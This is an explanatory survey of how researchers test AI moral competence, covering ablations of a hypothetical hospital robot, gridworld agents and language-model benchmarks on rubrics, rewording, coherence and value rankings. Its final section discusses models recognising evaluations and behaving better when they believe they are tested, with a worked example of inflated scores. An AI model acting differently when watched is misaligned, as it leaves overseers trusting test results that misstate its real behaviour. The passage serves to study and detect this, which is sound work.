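Suppose the researchers want to estimate *w*, the weight that the hospital robot gives to predicted outcomes. They simulate two robots, with *w* set to 0.2 and 0.9. Both go in when they hear a clear cry, so no analysis of that case could distinguish them. Only the second goes in when the noise is much fainter. A recovery test would show the researchers that they need the fainter noise before they spent a month observing a real ward.

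Tahmasebi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the weights in their two-step task. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, similarly tested whether trained agents' behaviour alone would reveal how much each agent cared about another. In their simulation, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and eat fruit of any colour. A short agent can't reach the trees and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see the colours, so it has to learn from the short agent's behaviour which fruit to hand over.

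The tall agent's reward at each step is

*r*(tall) − *β* · max(*R*(tall) − *R*(short), 0)

where *r* is the reward from eating and each *R* is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. If the tall agent is 4 ahead, a *β* of 0.75 costs it 3, and a *β* of 0.25 costs it 1. The researchers trained three tall agents, with a *β* of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then made helping more expensive by widening a desert between the red and the yellow fruit. The agent with the highest *β* kept helping most, the middle one helped less, and the one with the lowest *β* stopped once helping had a cost.

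Ranking the agents by their behaviour therefore gave the right order. With only three agents, however, a random ordering would be correct one time in six, and the test did not estimate the values of *β*. An agent might also keep crossing the desert because it is inflexible rather than because it cares. Mao and colleagues say that a fair test must show that the agent responds normally to an action's drawbacks when nothing moral is at stake, and they had not yet run that comparison. They doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

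### What simulated worlds can test

Julia Haas, one of Mao's coauthors, had earlier proposed "moral gridworlds", simple simulated environments in which agents learn to respond to moral considerations. In Haas's main example, an agent learns to balance profit against fairness in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) trained learning agents in this game against a computer model of a human player, which is faster and cheaper than using people.

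An agent that makes fair offers in the ultimatum game may only have learned that people refuse unfair ones. A minimal pair could test this by comparing the game with a version that differs only in that the other player can't refuse. An agent that values fairness should still share the money, while one that only wants the money should keep all of it once it has noticed the change.

Simulated worlds make such tests easy, because researchers can repeat the same scene thousands of times and change one detail. Researchers can also try ablations that would be dangerous on a ward. But a simulation may supply information that a robot would have to gather itself. In *MoralityGym*, the agent receives the position, number and type of the people and animals on the grid, so it never has to find out who is in danger. Mao and colleagues' world is better suited to studying attention, since each agent sees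 only part of its surroundings, but it contains just one other agent who might need help.

### A test plan for the hospital robot

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to its learned value of −0.75 for entering and its predicted value of 5.2 after a clear cry. The total value of entering is then 0.5 × 5.2 − 0.5 × 0.75, or about 2.2. After a faint noise, when the chance of a fall is only 0.2, the total is about −0.2.

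The designers also say that the robot has empathy. Empathy might direct the robot's attention to the cry, which it would otherwise filter out. Or empathy might set the value weight, so that without it the gain of 10 for finding a fallen patient becomes 0 and only the loss of 2 for a needless intrusion remains. The table gives the predicted choice for each version of the robot, with the total for entering in brackets. In the fourth column, the engineers remove the filter so the robot processes every input fully. The last column is a control with no moral content, in which the robot hears that its usual lift has broken down.

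| Component disabled | Clear cry | Faint noise | Clear cry, every input processed | Lift broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enters (2.2) | Stays out (−0.2) | Enters (2.2) | Finds another route |
| Learned values | Enters (2.6) | Enters (0.2) | Enters (2.6) | Finds another route |
| Outcome prediction | Stays out (−0.4) | Stays out (−0.4) | Stays out (−0.4) | Goes to the lift |
| Empathy, if it directs attention | Stays out (−1.4) | Stays out (−1.4) | Enters (2.2) | Finds another route |
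| Empathy, if it sets the value weight | Stays out (−0.8) | Stays out (−1.2) | Stays out (−0.8) | Finds another route |

Each version has a different pattern of behavior across the four cases, although no single case is enough to tell them all apart. The robot goes in when it hears a clear cry whether or not it has learned values. Only the robot without learned values goes in when it hears a faint noise, so that case can be used to check whether a robot has them.

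The fourth column tests whether empathy works through attention or value weight. If empathy works by directing attention, disabling it should make no difference when the robot processes everything anyway. If it works through value weight, a robot with empathy disabled will register the cry and work out that the patient may have fallen, but still drive past. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. Disabling empathy would impair detection if it works through attention, and the response if it works through value weight.

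As with the people sharing money, we can't separate these two effects using choices alone, so an analysis of the choices would fail a recovery test. If the robot takes in half of an interest worth 10 and gives it a weight of 0.8, the interest contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. It also contributes 4 if the robot takes it in fully and gives it a weight of 0.4. If the robot takes in the interest fully in both cases, the contributions are 8 and 4, so the two cases can be told apart.

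The engineers would have to check that full processing worked. The robot's logged estimate of the chance of a fall should be the same with and without empathy. If the estimate is still lower without empathy, some filtering remains, and the robot's refusal to enter is weak evidence about value weight. They should also check that removing the filter does not delay the decision, or they will be testing the effect of a time limit as well. If empathy affects both attention and value weight, full processing should remove only part of its effect.

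The designers should write down their predictions first, then test the robot with rooms and sounds it did not encounter in training. Otherwise they could explain almost any result afterwards, much as LIDA's designers could by adjusting its activations.

### When components compensate for each other

The plan assumes that disabling one component leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true. Suppose the robot has helped several patients after hearing a cry, and has learned a value of +4 for entering in that situation. The total is now 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.6. Without learned values it is 2.6, and without outcome prediction it is 2, so the robot enters either way. Someone who disabled one component at a time might conclude that neither matters, but disabling both brings the total to 0 and leaves the robot with no reason to enter.

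Engineers can guard against this by testing combinations of components. Three components that can each be on or off give eight versions of the robot, which is a manageable number, but ten would give 1,024. If the robot keeps learning during the tests, its remaining components may gradually take over the work of the missing one, so the engineers should turn learning off for the first tests. They can then turn it back on and see whether the lost behaviour returns. If it does, that would show that the robot can do without the component, even though it originally used it.

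An ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is. The prediction component has no input without the attention filter's output, so a fault in one looks like a fault in the other. Railton suggests that sensitivity to ethical features may be so closely tied to general intelligence that removing it would seriously damage other abilities. If so, a robot without empathy might fail to help because it had become worse at everything. The broken lift task tests for this, and a thorough plan would include many more ordinary tasks.

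The result of a test also depends on what replaces the component. The robot without learned values responds to a faint noise because its value for entering was set to 0, which makes entering as good as carrying on. If the engineers had used −0.75, the average for all the rooms on the ward, that robot would have stayed outside. They should try several replacements and trust a result more if it holds for all of them.

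## Testing the moral competence of language models

A language model has moral competence if it produces acceptable judgments because of the considerations that matter. Researchers have to infer this from patterns in the model's behaviour, because they can't test it by switching off one part, as engineers can with the hospital robot's empathy component. Developers train a language model as one network, without building separate parts for intuition, reasoning or empathy.

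Examining a network's internal activations provides limited evidence about how it makes moral judgments. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish moral dilemmas from neutral text. The probes were right 94% of the time on average across 15 kinds of dilemma, but each was tested on only about four cases. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also point out that a network may not use the information that a researcher can decode from it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered the activations, which made models respond more or less strongly to the context of a dilemma. This is closer to an ablation than probing is, but a change that affects a model's judgments may not reveal what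 normally determines them.

### Testing a model against its developer's specification

OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards that testers can use. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI describes faithfulness as the foundation. It says models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also explains how the model should act and why.

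Compliance with values is harder to score than compliance with rules. A tester can check the rule "never enter a patient's room uninvited" by counting uninvited entries. But to judge whether a robot that went in after hearing a cry struck the right balance between care and the patient's wishes, the tester has to decide what the specification requires in that case, and careful readers may disagree.

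*Governing AI through character*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning disputed moral ideas into principles, labels or scores that a company can train and test against. Principles such as being "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case, and different groups understand them differently. In these texts, Anthropic also treats some of Claude's disagreement as legitimate, such as refusing a harmful request, and some as misalignment. A compliance test depends on all these choices, so passing it is evidence of good judgment only to the extent that the choices were good.

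A model may also be able to describe a specification accurately without following it. Asking Claude what its constitution requires mostly tests its memory, particularly if the document was part of its training. A more revealing test is to put the model in a situation where the specification requires something awkward, without mentioning the document, and see what the model does.

### Three problems for any test

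Julia Haas and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May, a philosopher, does not think current systems have moral competence but allows that future ones might.

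One obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case, and that data probably contains most published dilemmas and the commentary on them. They therefore want new questions designed to mislead a model that guesses the expected answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a complicated family relationship, which a model relying on surface resemblance might mistake for incest.

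Moral considerations interact, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They propose varying many details in each question, some morally relevant and others not, to see whether the model's answers change only with the relevant ones. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

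The third problem is pluralism. According to Freire and colleagues, a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable standpoint of its own. UAB Reporter emphasises that morality varies across cultures and fields, and describes a proposal for a global effort to develop culturally specific tests. This is the least developed part of the programme. A model that answers differently in two countries may be following local norms or just agreeing with users. A tester could distinguish these by keeping the country the same and changing only the user's apparent opinions.

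### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

In most written dilemmas, the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, examined how models perform when they have to find those facts themselves. They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help.

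In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 dilemmas from published research. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each task. The researchers converted these choices into a score *β* for each model, with the human responses fixed at 0. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's response to the human one is

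1 / (1 + exp(−*β*))

No model did significantly worse than people on any task. GPT-4o did better than people on four of the five tasks. Its *β* of 0.33 for identifying features means assessors would prefer its response to a person's about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. Three of the six models now did worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a *β* of −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its response to a person's only about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a judgment. This suggests that the models had more trouble identifying relevant features than reasoning about them.

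The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the researchers used each model's first response but picked the best of several human responses for each story. They chose the best responses from professional philosophers in the same way, and assessors rated these no higher than the ordinary participants' responses. Either everyday stories do not call for philosophical training or ordinary assessors do not notice its benefits.

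In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models and a different method. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added irrelevant material, such as emotional stories, stray details or old chats about other subjects. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. If a model recognises those features, its two lists should have nearly the same meaning.

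The researchers used software that represents the meaning of each feature as a string of numbers and scores how similar any two features are. They paired each feature with its closest match on the other list and averaged the similarity scores. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while their lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller model, included as a check, fell to roughly the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect a large failure.

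The average similarity score could still miss a small but serious change. Suppose a model lists five features of the case about the hospital robot and the cry, but omits the patient's possible fall when an irrelevant story is added. If the other four features match perfectly and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.6, the average is 0.92. The researchers also pooled three responses before comparing the lists, so a model that listed the possible fall in only one of three attempts could get full credit. They acknowledge that a model could also look stable by writing the same generic list every time, although its lists for unrelated cases would then be equally similar, which would reveal the problem.

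### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades models on how they reason about a case, not on which option they choose. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it has to act by itself. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

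A rubric for the hospital robot might give +3 for recognising that the patient may have fallen, +2 for considering privacy and −3 for recommending that the robot ignore the cry. A response that mentions the fall (3 points), omits privacy (0) and does not recommend ignoring the cry (3) earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%.

The researchers mainly graded the models' chains of thought, or summaries of them where developers hid the full text. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. The high score for avoiding harm may mean little, since an empty response would satisfy any criterion that forbids a harmful recommendation.

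Scores on *MoReBench* barely correlated with scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Within several families of models, the smallest scored highest, probably because smaller models wrote longer chains of thought that mentioned more things. Chiu and colleagues therefore also calculated scores divided by length. This ranks a response that scores 60 in 3,000 characters below one that scores 40 in 1,000, even if the extra text contains the consideration that should have decided the case.

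They also tested whether models could reason within a named moral theory, which is relevant to the problem of pluralism. Models scored 66% on Kantian deontology and 65% on utilitarianism, compared with 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on a theory that bases morality on mutual advantage. A user who asks a model to adopt a less familiar moral view may therefore get worse reasoning.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the *MoReBench* scores underestimate the models. The philosophers' rubrics listed everything a good response might cover, while the models wrote ordinary responses, which seldom include every relevant point. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, the results were much better.

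| Model | Share of the human rubric covered by the model's own rubric | Score of its ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own requirement that criteria be general enough. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. One of Chiu and colleagues' own checks supports this criticism, since it suggests that good reasoning can get a middling score. They had experts write high-quality reasoning for 30 cases, and it scored only 0.53 out of 1, or 0.55 when the experts argued for the opposite conclusion.

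The models' success at writing rubrics is harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and old model, covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models know nearly as much about morality as large ones, or a long checklist of standard considerations is enough to do well. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric mainly shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a well-reasoned answer is a separate ability.

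They also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones, in a set of cases chosen to favour the humans. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44. It may simply have written more criteria, but a different grader would have ruled out the possibility that it favoured its own work.

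### Changes that should and should not alter a verdict

A model that lists the right considerations might still fail to act on them. Sauter and Schirmer tested how models' choices respond to context. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and wrote up to three variations of each. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. To reduce the influence of wording, they put each dilemma to 22 models in three question formats and two answer orders, with ten repetitions.

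Most models preferred to keep the rule in the original dilemmas. All three variations made nearly every model more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that started out more committed to the rules moved about as much as the others, and turning reasoning on made little difference.

Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on which details of the case change. Stating that breaking a rule would save lives draws attention to a reason for breaking it, while a vivid description of screams adds little information if the reader already knows that people are suffering. Many people would defend putting family first in private life but condemn a hospital robot that served its manufacturer's relatives before other patients.

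The variations also affected people's answers. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker had the largest effect, at 12 points. Spelling out the benefit had the smallest, at 8, but it had the largest average effect on the models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers in the same cases as people. With only 20 dilemmas, these comparisons are imprecise. If a model's shifts had a correlation of 0.4 with people's, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

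Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked for failures that nobody could defend on moral grounds. They argue that a system has to behave coherently before one can ask whether it follows the right values, and they measure four aspects of coherence. A model's verdicts should stay the same when only the wording changes. The verdicts should move in one direction or not at all as the stakes rise. The model should decide the same case the same way each time. It should never choose an option that everyone involved considers worse than another permitted option.

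Researchers gave nine models three scenarios, each with two defensible options. In the first, a monitoring agent finds a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can either answer a customer's question about data or refer the customer to a web page. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran every combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which extra facts made one option clearly better.

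In the worst case, rewording a scenario changed how often a model chose an option by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a swing of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The models mostly responded sensibly to rising stakes, but many came close to flipping a coin in the financial scenario. If a model chooses an option with probability *p*, its score for decisiveness is

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)

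which is 1 when the model always makes the same choice, 0.64 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when *p* is 0.5.

The overall score for a scenario is the geometric mean of the four measures, and the models' averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. A model can score well even if it rarely changes its decision when the circumstances change. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the data almost every time, even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It chose the clearly better option in only about 72% of the cases that had one, but its score of 0.81 was the highest of any model for that scenario.

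The measure of decisiveness is also debatable, because a model that splits its choices evenly between two defensible options might be representing real disagreement, as people do when they flip a coin to decide who gets a kidney. But a coin flip openly treats both patients alike, while the model's choice may depend on whether the prompt says "leak" or "spill". The effect of rewording is therefore a more serious finding than indecision.

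### Whether a model has a ranking of values

If a model weighs moral values against each other, its choices should form a ranking. A model that judges harm worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than disrespect, should also judge harm worse than disrespect, a property called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for transitivity in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using pairs of short descriptions of acts that violated seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Each of five models judged which violation was worse in 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity with the options in two orders.

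A set passes the most lenient test if a single ranking matches the model's more likely choice in every pair, and 36 of 60 sets passed. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9. Thirteen sets passed a third test of whether the model might be switching between several consistent rankings, as a system that represented many people's values might.

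The result on the lenient test is better than it sounds. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and a model that settled each pair by a coin flip would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. The models' choices therefore had considerable structure, but much of it may have come from the layout of the questions. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistency where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. It nearly reversed Grok's ranking for one set. A preference for whichever option comes first could cause these changes, and could even produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the pairs followed a fixed order.

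Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. An invented example with three values and two sets shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that the model judges the first violation worse.

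| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or betrayal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Betrayal or disrespect | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Harm or disrespect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the first set, the model judges harm worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than harm, so its judgments form a cycle. In the second set, it reverses all three judgments. On average, harm still ranks worst, followed by betrayal and then disrespect, an order the model followed in neither set.

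Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read each choice from the first word of the model's answer. Their results therefore concern the models' immediate answers, and the models might be more consistent if they reasoned first.

### Why the conclusions differ

Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models are significantly better at moral reasoning than researchers had believed. Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on these models are not yet "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Both teams tested GPT-5.4, so the age of the models does not explain the disagreement. GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88% of the human ones, but its average coherence score was 0.53, the lowest of the nine models.

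Both results can be true of one model. A person can name every consideration relevant to a decision and still be swayed by the wording of the question. Writing a rubric tests whether the model knows which considerations matter, while Libert and colleagues tested whether its decisions stay the same when those considerations don't change. A model with only the first ability could still be useful for advising a doctor, since the doctor makes the decision, but a robot that acts by itself also needs to decide consistently.

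Neither conclusion fully follows from its evidence. Zhu and Lazar's results provide little evidence about how well models weigh considerations once they have identified them, the skill on which models scored lowest in *MoReBench*. Libert and colleagues used only three scenarios, all of them close calls in their basic form, and a model that gives inconsistent verdicts on close calls may be consistent when the answer is obvious. To find out where the instability comes from, researchers could ask a model for both its list of considerations and its verdict on every paraphrase. If the verdict changes but the list doesn't, the problem is in how the model weighs the considerations, but if both change, the model may not be noticing the same things each time.

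Some of the earlier pessimism may also be out of date.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 14, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Zhu and Lazar | 11 main models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several smaller ones |
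| Kilov and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemma 4 31B |
| Libert and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 3.3 |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok |

By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and none of the studies lists them. The models in the 2025 experiments on noticing are several generations old. The results on rewording come from more recent models, so they are a better guide to current ones, but researchers would have to repeat the tests on current models to know whether the results hold.

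### Who grades the answers

*MoReBench* uses a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to decide whether a response meets each criterion. This grader scored 76 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with a human expert. The best grader that Chiu and colleagues tried scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. Random errors of this size would partly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a grader that consistently favoured a certain style would distort the ranking of the models.

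Kilov, Guyot and colleagues object that a grader can recognise that a response has missed something important only if the grader notices it too, which is the ability being tested. Detailed criteria written by people reduce this problem, because checking whether a response mentions a particular risk, such as a fall, is easier than thinking of that risk. Their own method needs no grader because it compares a model's responses with each other, but it can show only whether the model is consistent.

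Human graders disagree as well. In *Discerning What Matters*, an average of 72% to 73% of assessors sided with the majority on each comparison. This agreement is modest, since eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 64%. The experts who checked whether responses met the *MoReBench* criteria agreed more closely, but they were applying existing criteria. One expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it. Most of the 53 experts lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the rubrics may leave out considerations that matter more elsewhere.

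Comparisons between language models and people may partly compare models with other models, because people who answer online surveys may not be giving their own answers. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions, and another that found that contamination of 3% to 7% can distort results.

### Behaviour outside the test

Most of these tests have the same weakness as the moral Turing test: they measure what a model writes about a case, not how it acts. Libert and colleagues came closer to testing action by placing models in a simulated job, but each model entered a scripted story at its last step and made one choice. A robot on a ward would have to notice the problem earlier, while doing other work, and deal with the results of its past decisions.

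Test results can also change with settings unrelated to the model's values. In a simulated insider-trading case, Libert and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changed the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A hospital should therefore test the complete system it plans to use, with the same settings and instructions.

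A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. A model that takes a story about a runaway trolley to be an exercise may give the kind of answer expected in an exercise, without any plan to deceive.

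Recognising tests could greatly raise a model's score. Suppose a model behaves well in 99% of the situations it takes for tests and 80% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of test cases, it will score 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 97%. If it mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, it will behave well in about 81% of real situations. Rewording the cases or adding irrelevant details would not reveal the gap if every version still looked like a test.

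Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when a case seems real by varying how realistic the case is while keeping its moral content the same. They can also ask the model afterwards whether it treated the case as real, though its answer may be wrong. Records of actual use are the best source of realistic cases, provided researchers protect the privacy of the people recorded. For a hospital robot, engineers could replay a night's sensor recordings from an ordinary ward, change one so that a patient cries out, and check whether the robot responds as it did in a written test.
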